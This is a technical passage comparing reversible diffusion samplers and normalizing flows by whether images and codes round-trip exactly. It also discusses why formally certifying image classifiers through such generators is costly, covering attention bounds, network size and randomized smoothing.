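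Later samplers mainly reduce the cost or follow the diffusion process more accurately. *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) sought an exact inverse without EDICT's doubled number of network evaluations. O-BELM, the sampler that *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026) uses, computes each state from the two before it:

x_{i−1} = a·x_{i+1} + b·x_i + c·ε(x_i).

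The network takes only the middle state as input, and that state is known in both directions, so one can solve the same equation for x_{i+1}. The exact code again consists of two neighboring states.

*Rex* (2025) constructs a family of reversible solvers and cites a proof that EDICT is a "zero-order method", meaning that smaller steps need not bring its result closer to the true diffusion process. This affects how realistic the images near the photograph are, but not coverage, which depends only on reversibility. *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing* (2026) distinguishes exactly reversible samplers from techniques that only reduce DDIM's error, for example by retraining the model to vary more smoothly. These techniques do not help with coverage because they do not make the sampler exactly reversible.

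Rounding error remains a problem for all of these generators. *Contrastive Diffusion Alignment* (2025) warns that tiny differences from floating-point arithmetic, or from processing images in different batches, can grow during inversion.

The next table shows both round trips for the complete pipelines, assuming exact arithmetic and the same guidance in both directions. The last column gives the size of the code relative to the image.

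| Pipeline | Image round trip | Code round trip | Size of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARFlow without denoising | Exact | Exact | 1 |
| TARFlow with denoising | Inexact | Inexact | 1 |
| NFM-D | Exact | Exact | 1 |
| STARFlow | Inexact | Inexact | 1/48 |
| EDICT on pixels | Exact | Inexact | 2 |
| EDICT on autoencoder codes | Inexact | Inexact | 1/24 |

The pipelines with small codes, which would give a verifier fewer dimensions to search, are the ones that do not return the photograph.

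### What a verifier would have to process

The TARFlow, STARFlow and EDICT papers are about generating and editing images, and none of them computes a certificate. To certify a classifier that takes pixels as input through one of these generators, a verifier would have to bound the generator's output over an entire set of latents.

Attention makes this difficult because it multiplies varying values by varying weights. Suppose a layer averages two values that are both 1, with weights w and 1 − w, where w is between 0.4 and 0.6. The result is always 1, but interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately and gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. Attention also bends straight segments into curves, so GenProve's exact method for following segments does not apply.

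In TARFlow, these errors would build up through a chain of about 65,000 attention layers before reaching the last patch. Decoding a 64 × 64 image takes 1,023 steps in each of eight blocks, and each step passes through eight attention layers. If each step made the bounds 1 percent too wide, they would be 26,000 times too wide after a single block. EDICT's chain is shorter but has larger parts. Fifty steps require 100 noise predictions, and with text guidance each prediction takes two runs of the diffusion network.

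The networks are also far larger than those in the earlier proofs. By a rough count, the TARFlow that scores 2.99 bits per dimension has 200 million hidden activations for one image, not counting the attention weights. That is a thousand times as many as in the decoder that Hanspal and Lomuscio's verifier could not handle. At 64 × 64 pixels, a ball of codes would have 12,288 dimensions, although a segment has only one.

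Restricting the flow to simpler layers would make verification easier but the images worse. VeriFlow requires a constant Jacobian determinant, which TARFlow has if every α is 0. Setting every α to 0 raised the FID from 5.7 to 51.0 in the ablation by Zhai's team, and the attention layers would still not be piecewise affine.

Sampling avoids the need to compute bounds, but every sample must still be decoded. At the reported speed of two minutes for 32 images, decoding the 100,000 noisy codes of a standard randomized smoothing certificate would take more than four days for one photograph. The certificate would also apply only to a smoothed classifier, as with LASSI.

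LASSI's design avoids most of these obstacles because its proof leaves out the generator. TARFlow could replace Glow in LASSI, and it encodes faster than it generates. Without the denoising step, decoding a code and re-encoding the result returns the same code and LASSI's proof holds, but the certified variations are then the flow's noisy outputs. Denoising a variation changes its code, so the proof no longer covers the clean picture that a person would inspect. NFM-D would not have this problem because it generates clean pictures directly. With either model, LASSI would still need an accurate classifier on the flow's codes, which was already difficult to train with Glow.
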